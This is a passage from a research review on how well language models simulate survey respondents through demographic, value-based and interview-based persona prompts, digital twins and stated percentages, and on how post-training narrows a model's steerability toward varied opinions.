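In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) tested whether the demographic profile in a prompt has to belong to the respondent whose answers the model is predicting. They used 1,000 respondents to a Pew poll on economic inequality and 1,513 US respondents to a survey on national identity. Every prompt contained eight of the respondent's earlier answers. Some prompts added the respondent's own record of 15 demographic facts, and others added a random respondent's record. For the Pew poll, they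 also tried shorter profiles taken from a census file or a synthetic persona. With the eleven open-weight models, adding the respondent's own record improved estimates for the whole population, but most of the improvement remained when a census record or synthetic persona replaced it. Only comparisons between groups required the respondent's own record. A more accurate national estimate is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict how different kinds of people answer.

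### The wrong centre

Types A and B from the previous section are two equally common groups whose answers average 2 and 3. A model with the wrong centre might put the averages at 2.5 and 3.5. A model with too little spread might answer only 2 for type A and only 3 for type B, as in the earlier example. A model might also exaggerate the difference between the groups, with averages of 1.5 and 3.5, or erase it by putting both at 2.5. Any of these figures may change when the researcher rewords the prompt. The *topline*, the overall result that a poll reports first, shows the wrong centre but not the lost spread or either error about the difference, because those leave the overall average at 2.5.

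Demographic persona prompts can produce large errors in estimates of average opinion. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, gave about 30 models the profiles of respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 17,000 Americans, and asked for each person's position on 30 policies. The median error in a policy's overall support ranged from 6.5 percentage points for the best models to 23 for the worst. Gemini 3 Flash was among the best, at 6.7 points, but its median errors were 20 points for Democrats, 14 for independents and 33 for Republicans. Errors in opposite directions must therefore have largely canceled out in the total.

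Every model whose errors the working paper breaks down by party did worse on Republicans than on Democrats. The paper also concludes that performance deteriorates for uncommon groups such as Black Republicans, but its figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo only partly support this. The mean error was 27 points for Black Republicans and 29 for white Republicans, compared with 21 for Black Democrats and 17 for white Democrats, so party made more difference than rarity. With only 121 Black Republicans in the survey, the human figures for that group are uncertain by several points.

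Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared persona prompts with a stricter baseline that predicts the survey's overall average for every group. The study covers ten surveys from the United States and Canada on health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values, and defines groups by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Three leading models prompted with personas were less accurate about these groups than the baseline. They did worst on people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and on racial and ethnic minorities.

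The overall average is a hard baseline to beat where groups barely differ. If two equal-sized groups support a policy at 48% and 52%, the average is only two points off for each, so a model has to be more accurate than that. Calculating the average also requires survey data, which a researcher with a new question doesn't have.

The result is similar for individuals. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. The test used 10 questions from the American General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, covering 63 countries. The models at best tied with the table on the American questions and were 11 to 22 points less accurate on the cross-national ones. Exact-match accuracy favors a table of most common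 answers, as shown earlier, but the models also did worse than the table on measures that reward a correct distribution. *SocioBench* (2025), which covers more than 30 countries, reports 30% to 40% accuracy in simulating individuals, which is hard to judge without a similar baseline.

### Too little spread within groups

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large Language Models that Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups*, compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. Models prompted to adopt an identity gave less varied answers than people who held it. Their answers were also often closer to what outsiders thought group members would say than to what members said. One explanation is that online text seldom states who wrote it. A phrase such as "a blind person" appears mostly in text about blind people, much of it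 written by sighted people, so prompting a model with that label may produce an outsider's view.

Language models' answers also vary less than people's on ordinary survey questions. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), researchers registered their predictions before comparing them with residents' answers to 22 questions. The simulated respondents agreed with each other more than the residents did. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) also reports that models use a restricted range of answers.

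### Differences exaggerated or erased

The studies seem to disagree about whether models make groups look too different or too similar. Chen and colleagues find that models strongly exaggerate group differences. In their American data, a person's politics explains about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, but in the models' answers it explains up to about 67%. By the law of total variance, that share rises if the groups' averages move apart or if members of each group become more alike. For it to rise from 1.5% to 67%, the ratio of between-group to within-group variance must grow about 130-fold. If the variance within groups stayed the same, the gaps between their averages would have to be more than 11 times as wide. If the gaps stayed the same, the variance within groups would have to fall by more than 99%. A high share can therefore be another sign that models understate the variation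 within groups.

However, the simulated answers also exaggerate the gaps between groups. When Chen and colleagues used them to decide which group to target, the gaps were two to four times their real size. The answers pointed to the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases and, on the cross-national questions, showed a division that did not exist among real people in up to 41% of cases. Pew's 2026 experiment also found exaggerated differences, along with some answers that looked nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

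Wang, Shan and Ku, by contrast, find that their models made groups look more alike than they were, even when the prompt included the respondent's own record. The models preserved differences in circumstances such as savings and debts, but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes toward government and inequality. The errors were largest for religion and ethnic origin.

Differences in study design probably explain some of this conflict. Eight earlier answers give a model a good deal of information about a person, which leaves less for a stereotype to fill in. Wang, Shan and Ku also examine only pairs of groups whose real answers differ by at least five points, so their main measures cannot detect divisions that exist only in a model's answers. The topic also matters. Ratto finds that models compress group differences on some topics and exaggerate them on others, and rarely reproduce which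 groups differ most. For example, they erase differences in people's reports of access to services but sharpen some differences by education, sex and race. Different models can misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question, which makes a general correction difficult.

A model can get a group difference right for the wrong reason. Wang, Shan and Ku examined models' responses to prompts that paired a respondent's earlier answers with a random stranger's profile. They sorted the responses once by the respondents' real groups and once by the groups named in the borrowed profiles. Sorting by the borrowed profiles produced more group differences, so the models were relying more on the demographic label than on the respondent's earlier answers. Researchers often validate a simulated panel by checking that it reproduces known differences between groups, and a model that follows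 labels can pass that check. *Plausible but Not Valid* swapped demographic details in otherwise unchanged prompts and found that models react to every field they receive, including where people show no such effect.

Simulated people's opinions are also much more closely linked than real people's. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found this when they compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. A researcher looking for simulated voters with unusual combinations of views would find too few.

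### Sensitivity to the prompt

Shor and colleagues also tested whether the order of the facts in a persona matters. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the profiles of 200 respondents and shuffled the demographic and ideological details 100 times, keeping the wording and information the same. Estimated support for a policy differed by 6 to 20 points between the lowest and highest runs, and by more than 10 points on 13 of the 30 questions. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%.

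These are the extremes of 100 runs. Most runs varied much less, with a standard deviation of 1.3 to 4 points depending on the question. Some of that could be randomness in the model's output, since 200 independent answers at even odds would give a standard deviation of about 3.5 points between runs. The test also covers only one old model. Still, it shows that two runs of a persona study can produce quite different results even when they contain exactly the same facts, and that a margin of error based only on the number of simulated respondents would be misleading.

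*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) used personas with four demographic attributes and found that the match with human answers also changed sharply depending on whether the model had to choose an option or state probabilities. The researchers, who declare a commercial interest in synthetic panels, warn that a better match with the population's totals can come with less faithful individual respondents. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that changes that improve agreement with individuals worsen the match with the distribution. Tuning a prompt on one measure is therefore risky if the study needs the other.

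### Where demographic prompts do fairly well

These prompts work best for estimating overall results on familiar questions. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* compared simulated answers with a survey of 1,500 American adults and found that models could approximate the answers to the most commonly asked poll questions but failed on most new questions and on subgroups. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Chen and colleagues also found that models matched overall distributions reasonably well while distorting those of groups. Familiar subject matter probably helps with groups too. Meister and colleagues found that models were easier to steer toward a demographic group's opinions on OpinionQA, which asks about values directly, than toward its taste in books. Human participants asked to guess also did better on the opinions.

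Consensus also makes answers easier to predict, though it may make the persona unnecessary. In experiments by Fröhling and colleagues, models without any persona did better on questions where people largely agreed than on contested ones. A model's own confidence can also separate easier cases from harder ones. When Shor and colleagues had models rate their confidence in each answer, Gemma 3 12B matched 69% of respondents' answers overall and 83% of those it rated as high-confidence, but only about a third of its answers were high-confidence. Keeping just those answers would leave out many of the people whose views are hard to guess.

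Rough comparisons between questions may need less precision than polling does. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, the simulated and real average answers ranked the 22 questions similarly, with a correlation of 0.71. For three of the four group comparisons tested, the simulation also predicted which questions would divide the groups and in which direction. It was less reliable on the level of the answers. Simulated residents reported walking a few times a week, while real ones reported walking a few times in the past month. A researcher could use such a simulation to drop a question on which nearly everyone would agree, but not to estimate how often people walk.

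### Whether newer models do better

Much of this evidence comes from small or old models, and the 2023 results describe systems that few people still use. Newer models have not clearly fixed the problems. When Verasight switched to GPT-5 and added written reasoning and extra information about respondents, accuracy did not reliably improve, and the result for attitudes to immigration was off by 11.3 points. Chen and colleagues found that their larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest Llama. Shor and colleagues' tables show that bigger models predict individuals better on average but exaggerate the distance between the parties more.

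The most recent models named in these studies are GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, which Wang, Shan and Ku tested on the Pew poll alongside the older GPT-4.1. They conclude that errors about groups persist in larger models, but their evidence comes mainly from open-weight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, so it is weaker for the largest commercial systems. In a December 2026 study, Ratto describes the three models tested as leading ones and still finds that the overall survey average predicts groups better than they do.

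## Survey comparisons of richer prompts

Demographic personas may fail because they contain too little information rather than because prompting itself fails. Researchers have tried richer prompts, from a single stated value to the transcript of a two-hour interview. Most of these prompts contain people's survey answers or something close to them. Choosing between prompting and fine-tuning therefore often means choosing whether to put human data in the prompt or in the weights.

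### Personas built from values

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) describes people by their values. It uses the ten survey items with which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel placed countries on a map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. For every possible answer to each item, a language model writes one sentence beginning with "You". A persona consists of the sentences that match one real respondent's answers. Part of an invented persona in this style might read: "You find homosexuality hard to justify, but you are not conservative about everything. You have signed a petition, though politics takes up little of your time." Qualifications such as "but you are not conservative about everything"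 make the model less likely to infer a whole personality from one answer. Personas without them gave less accurate results.

To simulate Moldova, the researchers draw Moldovan respondents from the World Values Survey, turn each into a persona, record the model's answer probabilities for each persona, and average them. If the model gives one persona 70/20/10/0 across four options and another 10/20/40/30, the average is 40/20/25/15. Since the personas come from real respondents, each combination of values appears about as often as it does in the country.

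The researchers tested 12 models on ten countries, using survey questions that the personas left out, and measured the gap between the predicted and actual average answers. For most pairings of model and country, value personas came closer than demographic personas or a prompt that named the country. The gains were largest for countries such as Ghana, which models otherwise predict poorly. Personas written in sentences also worked better than listing the same respondent's raw answers as examples. But the test questions are closely related to the persona items. For example, the personas cover attitudes to homosexuality, and the test asks whether divorce is justifiable. The method therefore suits a researcher who wants to add questions to an existing survey better than one who has no survey of the country.

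Even with value personas, the simulated answers varied much less than the human ones. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities, but it also pulls the average answer toward the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore adjust each probability p(k) to

q(k) ∝ p(k)^(1/T) exp(β r(k)),

where r(k) is the number of the answer option, T is the temperature, and β takes whatever value keeps the average answer unchanged. Suppose the model gives a persona 5/70/20/5 on a four-point scale, with an average of 2.25. A temperature of 2 alone changes this to 13/48/26/13 and moves the average to 2.39. With β at about −0.19, the result is 17/51/23/9. The average is still 2.25, and the standard deviation has risen from 0.62 to 0.84.

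The researchers fit T for each question on all the other questions, and the corrected spread came much closer to the human one. This correction adds disagreement only within personas. It doesn't change each persona's average, so any error in the differences between types of people remains.

### Anchoring a simulated person on one value

A much shorter prompt can improve those correlations. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranges 19 basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as independence and a taste for novelty, tend to go together, while opposite values, such as independence and conformity, conflict. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave six models a 57-item questionnaire about these values, with all the items in a single session. In their *Value Anchoring* prompt, they told the model to answer as a person who holds one particular value,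 such as obeying all rules and laws.

The researchers ran each prompt 300 times per model and calculated how strongly the values correlated across runs. They used the correlations to place the values on a flat map and did the same for 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. They then added up the squared distances between matching points, so a sum of 0 means the maps coincide.

| Prompt, at temperature 0 | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
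|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Name only | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Demographic facts and a hobby | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Persona written by the model | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Value Anchoring | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Value Anchoring usually came closest, though a persona that GPT-4 wrote for itself did nearly as well, and demographic facts did slightly better with Gemma 2 27B at temperature 0.7. One stated value was enough for the models to answer coherently about the rest. They scored the anchored value highest and scored other values lower the farther they lay from it on the circle.

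This prompt needs no individual records, but the researchers took its anchors from a standard list of values, which doesn't show how common each value is in any country. A pollster would still need survey data to know how many simulated people should put obedience first. The test also covers only the questionnaire that measures the theory, so it doesn't show whether anchoring would produce realistic combinations of views on topics such as taxes and immigration.

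### Two-hour interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) put much more information about each person into the prompt. An AI voice interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS) and took it again two weeks later. The researchers prompted a model with each person's transcript to predict that person's first set of answers.

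*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) cites the best-known result, that the simulations reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own two weeks later. The current version of the study behind that result excludes 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview and reports 83% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus 5.5. Giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75% on the same scale, so these percentages are less impressive than they sound.

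| Basis of the prediction | Exact matches on 150 GSS questions |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Short self-description by the participant | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The demographic prompt was barely more accurate than giving everyone the same answer. Adding the interview and survey answers closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic prompt's accuracy and the consistency of people's own answers.

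Most of the benefit came from the facts in the interviews rather than from the way people spoke. A bullet-point summary of the interview reached 68.7%, and a transcript with 80% of its content removed still reached 67.1%. The interviews directly stated the answer to about one scored question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who says they are a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

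The interviews did not improve predictions of people's choices in five economic games played for real money, in which participants decided how much to share or whether to trust a partner. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with both interview and survey answers in the prompt, 0.27 with demographic facts, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. People's accounts of their lives may not reveal how they act when money is at stake. After the data collection and first analyses, three of the researchers cofounded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind.

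### Digital twins

A *digital twin* is a model prompted with one real person's earlier answers to predict that person's other answers. Peng and colleagues built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions covering demographics, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences, about 128,000 characters of text per person. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new preregistered studies and compared 1,784 participants with their twins on 164 outcomes, ranging from attitudes toward hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation.

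Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, with the gap expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. Guesses near the middle of the scale tend to score well on this measure, so the twin's accuracy needs to be compared with the baselines.

| Prompt, with GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
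|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record of earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record was no more accurate than the demographic facts, within statistical error. It did improve the correlation, which measures whether people who give higher answers have twins that do too. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while twins might answer 3 and 5. The average error is one point in both cases, but only the twins put the two people in the right order. Even so, a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

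The study describes five distortions. The first is *insufficient individuation*, meaning that the twins varied less than the people they represented on 154 of the 164 outcomes and answered more like a model with no personal information than like those people. The second is *stereotyping*, since the twins' answers were even closer to those of demographic personas. The third is *representation bias*, meaning that the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The twins also showed *ideological biases*, such as more trust in other people and more acceptance of algorithmic hiring. The last distortion is *hyper-rationality*, meaning that the twins were too well informed and too strategic. They scored perfectly on factual questions that participants often got wrong.

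Park and colleagues report the opposite result on individuation. With interview and survey answers in the prompt, Opus 5.5 matched the real person on 73% of answers, compared with 64% for a simulation with no personal information. The disagreement may come from how closely the information in the prompt relates to the question being predicted. Answers to the GSS and a conversation about politics, family and work are good evidence about other GSS answers, while a personality test reveals much less about whether someone will share a particular article. Peng and colleagues' twins also looked better in an earlier test on held-out questions from the original data collection, where they reached 88% of people's own consistency, though that test had no demographic baseline. A better model probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement, because the older GPT-4o also gained nine points from the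 interviews, while Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and found no setup with a correlation above 0.232.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested digital twins on a Dutch panel that surveys the same households every year. The prompts used a person's answers from before 2023 to predict that person's later ones. The fullest prompt contained 34 background facts, a written summary of earlier answers, and the earlier answers closest in meaning to the new questions. With GPT-5.4, exact matches on the panel's regular questions rose from 47.8% with no personal information to 50.7% with the background facts and 53.1% with the fullest prompt.

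The overall distributions improved more than the individual predictions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match, fell from 0.530 with no personal information to 0.375 with background facts and 0.306 with the fullest prompt. Background facts alone accounted for more than two thirds of the improvement, though some of that may come from varying the prompt, as with demographic personas. Twins predicted best where people largely agreed and worst for people with unusual patterns of answers, who are the most important people to represent in a survey of values.

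### Stated percentages

Asking the model to state percentages requires no simulated people. The table gives the total variation distances that Meister and colleagues measured, averaged over opinion questions and tastes in books. Uniform guessing gives a distance of 0.363.

| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
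| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

All three models did worse than uniform guessing when the researchers used token probabilities and better when they asked for percentages. On American opinions and books, GPT-4's stated percentages were also closer than human participants' estimates (0.204 against 0.250). Those estimates are a weak benchmark, because people are poor at judging their political opponents' views.

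Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, show that the advantage of stated percentages comes from better matching how widely human answers vary. They compared three open-weight models with the World Values Survey using entropy, which is higher when answers are more evenly spread. Average entropy was 0.77 for people, 0.17 to 0.51 for the models' token probabilities, and 0.83 to 0.87 for their stated percentages. The stated percentages slightly overstated human disagreement, but they were much closer to the human average than the token probabilities, which understated it. The stated percentages were no better overall than the token probabilities at identifying the most common human answer.

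Flat predictions can match a country's answers closely even when the model has learned little about that country. When Liu and colleagues asked OLMo 3.1 32B for percentages without naming a country, only one of 66 countries and regions matched the result better than Mongolia, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian answers happen to be spread almost evenly across the options, so a flat prediction fits them well.

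Stated percentages also poorly predict how the same model will answer as a respondent. When the prompt named a group, the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the model's own top answer on 37% of questions. Meister and colleagues suggest using a random number generator to draw simulated answers from the percentages, but drawing each answer separately again loses the correlations between answers.

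Newer models still make large errors. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measure a model's accuracy by the size of the random sample of people that would have the same average squared error. Across 961 questions from older surveys, the 16 models tested were as accurate as samples of between 6 and 23 people, with Claude Fable 5.2 the most accurate. A sample of 23 has a typical error of about 10 percentage points on a question that divides the public 60/40. On 250 questions from polls that took place after the models' training, the best model matched a sample of 49, which has a typical error of about 7 points on a 60/40 question. The tenth of questions with the largest errors accounted for half of the best model's squared error on the older surveys. Simulating a panel of 16 personas was not consistently more accurate than asking once for percentages.

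### Human data in the prompt

Bang and colleagues found a much larger effect from adding real results to the prompt. On 246 questions from a weekly American poll, Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents by itself. It was worth 38.5 with the results of three other questions from the same poll, 45 with ten, and 50.5 with half the survey. Recent results from other pollsters barely helped. The gains were largest when the prompt included a question from the same series, such as the favourability of another politician.

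The change was even greater for subgroups. Without real survey results in the prompt, Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as surveying 27 members of the group. When the prompt included the whole population's answers to the same question, they were as accurate as surveying 163. Using the population's answers unchanged as the estimate for the group was only as accurate as surveying 15. The model evidently knows a good deal about how groups differ from the average but is often wrong about the average itself, which it also has to estimate when given a demographic prompt.

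Real answers can also correct stereotypes. Meister and colleagues found that models playing Democrats said they were "very likely" to read a given book 25% of the time, compared with 12% for real Democrats. Adding the group's answers about five similar books greatly reduced the error. (Suh and colleagues use prompts of this kind as a comparison for fine-tuning.)

But the data has to be relevant. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write personas from people's film reviews, shopping histories and answers to unrelated surveys. A prompt with a single demographic fact matched the GSS more closely, with a total variation distance of 0.151, than personas from shopping histories (0.163), film reviews (0.169) or the unrelated surveys (0.167 to 0.192). This was partly because the model had to guess each person's demographics and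 often guessed wrong. Personas built from other answers to the target survey did better, and improved as the researchers included more answers. Value profiles, which summarise a person's values from their earlier judgments, apply a similar idea to annotators.

Park and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same model, Qwen3.5-27B. With interviews and survey answers in the prompt and no further training, it matched 69.0% of GSS answers. Fine-tuning it on other participants' records and their answers to the target questions raised this to 75.2%, a gain of about 6 points. When the researchers fine-tuned it with demographic facts in place of the interviews and survey answers, it reached only 62.2%, 13 points lower. Rich prompts and fine-tuning therefore complement each other, but the comparison favors fine-tuning because the fine-tuned model had seen other people's answers to the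 test questions.

### What the extra information buys

Value personas mainly improve estimates of a country's average answer, and calibration restores much of the missing spread. A value anchor makes a simulated person's values consistent with each other, while stated percentages give a more realistic distribution for one question at a time. Interviews and earlier answers help predict how a particular person will respond, as long as they cover similar topics. Park and colleagues measured how much such information also makes the simulated population resemble the real one.

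| Measure | Demographic facts | Interview and survey answers | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread ratio | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| W1, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to the real ones | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

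Rich prompts removed roughly half of each error. A spread ratio of 0.87 still means that about a quarter of the human variance is missing, and the simulated people's opinions remain nearly twice as strongly correlated as real people's. The fine-tuned Qwen model did better on spread and correlation but did not eliminate the errors either.

Jia and colleagues found a more complete failure when they clustered respondents by their answers and did the same with the twins. They scored the agreement between the two groupings on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, the best scored 0.133 on the panel's regular questions and nearly all the others scored 0. A researcher could use these twins to estimate how many people give each answer, but not to identify groups of people with similar answers.

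## Training experiments on what post-training does to steerability

Even with hours of interview material in the prompt, simulated people remain too alike and their opinions too closely linked. One possible cause is post-training. To test this, Dierking and colleagues trained their own models and tested them repeatedly during training, because surveying a finished assistant doesn't show how the model would have answered without post-training.

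### Training a model toward one side

The experiments used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable answers from opposite poles of one of the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open, and the answer reflects how a person feels about uncertainty. Another asks whether to defend one's view against a team leader or defer to the leader's experience.

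For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each pole, which makes twelve copies per setting. They used three methods:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the answer at the chosen pole.
- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the reward-model training described in the section on theory.
- *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) has the same goal but adjusts the model directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model.

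The experiments applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. The training data excluded all questions about work and family, and a third of the other questions.

Three prompts then tested each saved copy on the held-out questions. A neutral prompt named no perspective and measured the model's default answer. A steering prompt described one pole as a principle and told the model to follow it without exception. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for both poles. A recognition prompt also described a pole, but asked which of the two answers matched it, regardless of which the model would choose, and the model again had to be right for both poles. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1, including a later repair described below.

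| Llama 3.1, held-out questions | Before training | After SFT toward one pole | After further training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained pole by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both poles | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the answers for both poles | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-form default, from 4 (balanced) to 7 (trained pole) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-form answers under instruction, from 4 (ignored) to 7 (followed) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

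The default starts at 50% because the figures average over copies trained in opposite directions. The default collapsed completely, and steerability fell quickly, to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 training updates. Steerability also fell on new topics, ending at 1% on the questions about work and family. The copies had learned a general leaning toward one pole rather than specific answers about travel or school.

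Steerability lasted longer in free-form answers. When the researchers removed the options and asked for a few sentences supporting the pole that training opposed, another model's ratings of the answers fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on the seven-point scale. This was still on the requested side of neutral, although the same copies almost never chose the requested option in the multiple-choice test. GPT-4.1 mini kept arguing for the opposing pole through most of its training and got worse only at the last two checkpoints. Testing a persona only with multiple-choice questions may therefore underestimate what the model can still express.

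A model can have a strong default without losing this much steerability. Under DPO, the default collapsed almost completely at every training strength tested. Steerability stayed above 80% at β = 0.5 but fell below 25% at β = 20, where the KL penalty is weaker. These results fit the reweighting formula.

The free-form results under RLHF fit it less well. Steerability declined with longer training, and the copies trained at β = 10 ended less steerable (4.31) than those at β = 1,000 (5.38), even though their default had hardly moved. Many copies trained at low β also gave malformed answers or put little probability on either option, so the decline may reflect general damage to the model rather than a change in its values.

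Dierking and colleagues also simulated disagreement among the people who supply the preferences by reversing the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. With a 75/25 split, the default at β = 1,000 favored the majority's pole on 93% of questions, about the same as with unanimous preferences (92%). With a 55/45 split, this fell to 70%. The reward model had mostly removed the 75/25 disagreement before the language model was trained on it, because it scored the majority's answer higher on nearly every question. However, each question carried only one preference, so the reward model's training data never included conflicting preferences about the same question.

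### Failing to recognise a view or refusing to give it

A model that ignores a steering instruction may be unable to recognise the answer the instruction calls for, or it may recognise that answer and still give its trained one. The steering and recognition prompts differ only in the task, so comparing their results on each question separates these cases. On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. In a small share of the failures, the model recognised the right answer but did not give it.

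The researchers then trained the collapsed Llama copies further on recognition questions alone. Steerability returned to 95%, slightly above its starting level, while the default stayed on the trained pole for 90% of questions. Developers could therefore keep a chosen default and still restore much of the ability to take other views. However, the extra training also led some copies to produce many unusable free-form answers, and in one only 21% were valid. The recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, so part of the gain in steerability may come from practice with the format.

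"Failure to recognise" may overstate what the models lost. A model that guessed would pass the recognition test on about a quarter of the questions, because passing requires the right answer for both poles. The trained copies passed on 11%, so they must often have picked the trained pole's answer even when the prompt described the other one. A habit of choosing that answer regardless of the question would produce the same score without any loss of understanding. The free-form answers and the small number of updates needed for the repair also suggest such a habit.

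A replication used 719 political questions from Pew polls on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans had opposite majorities of more than 65%. Training toward one group lowered steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%. Lost recognition therefore cannot explain the loss of steerability on these questions, although training on recognition again improved both, raising recognition to 64% and steerability to 66%.

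The starting figure of 46% matters more for persona prompting. Before the experiment, the model could answer for both groups on fewer than half of the questions, even though these two groups disagree more sharply than almost any others in American politics.

### How one-sided ordinary training is

These experiments deliberately used training data in which all examples, or a fixed majority, pushed the model toward one pole of one dimension. Commercial post-training has many aims, and most of its examples have nothing to do with cultural values. GPT-4.1 mini was also already a finished assistant before the experiment began, so its results show the effect of further training rather than the effect of turning a base model into an assistant.

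In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models through training on widely used datasets. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was supportive, opposed or neutral on the issue. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the answers most, and the changes came early. Training one Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, raised support for immigration by 15 points.

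Preference training on a standard dataset usually changed the models' values less, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same stance. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs with opposing stances, preference training did shift the models' values. Ordinary preference data therefore contains a much weaker signal about values than the data in the one-sided experiments. The supervised stage can still shift a model's values a long way, sometimes toward neutrality, but a neutral model matches a divided public no better than a model that takes either side. The study measured only the models' defaults, so it doesn't show how much steerability ordinary training removes.

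### Base models compared with their assistants

Developers of open models often release both the base model and the assistant made from it. Comparing the two shows the effect of real post-training, but not which part of it is responsible. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Its test collection, Spectrum Suite, draws on more than 40 sources for over 90 tasks with no single right answer, such as predicting a person's survey responses, judging which chatbot reply someone will prefer, or continuing a series of random draws.

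The experiments mainly used examples to steer the models. The prompt contained several of one person's answers, and the model had to predict the next, much as a digital twin does. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, examples in the prompt worked at least as well after post-training as before. The drop in accuracy was therefore specific to tasks where the model has to give up its own expectations.

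On World Values Survey data, post-training made Gemma's best guess only slightly less accurate, but it left almost no probability for other answers. Given some of a person's answers, the base model predicted the next one correctly 42.1% of the time, and the assistant 40.4%. But the average loss (the −log p from the earlier section on theory) rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means that the base model typically gave the person's real answer a probability of about 22%, and the assistant about 2%.

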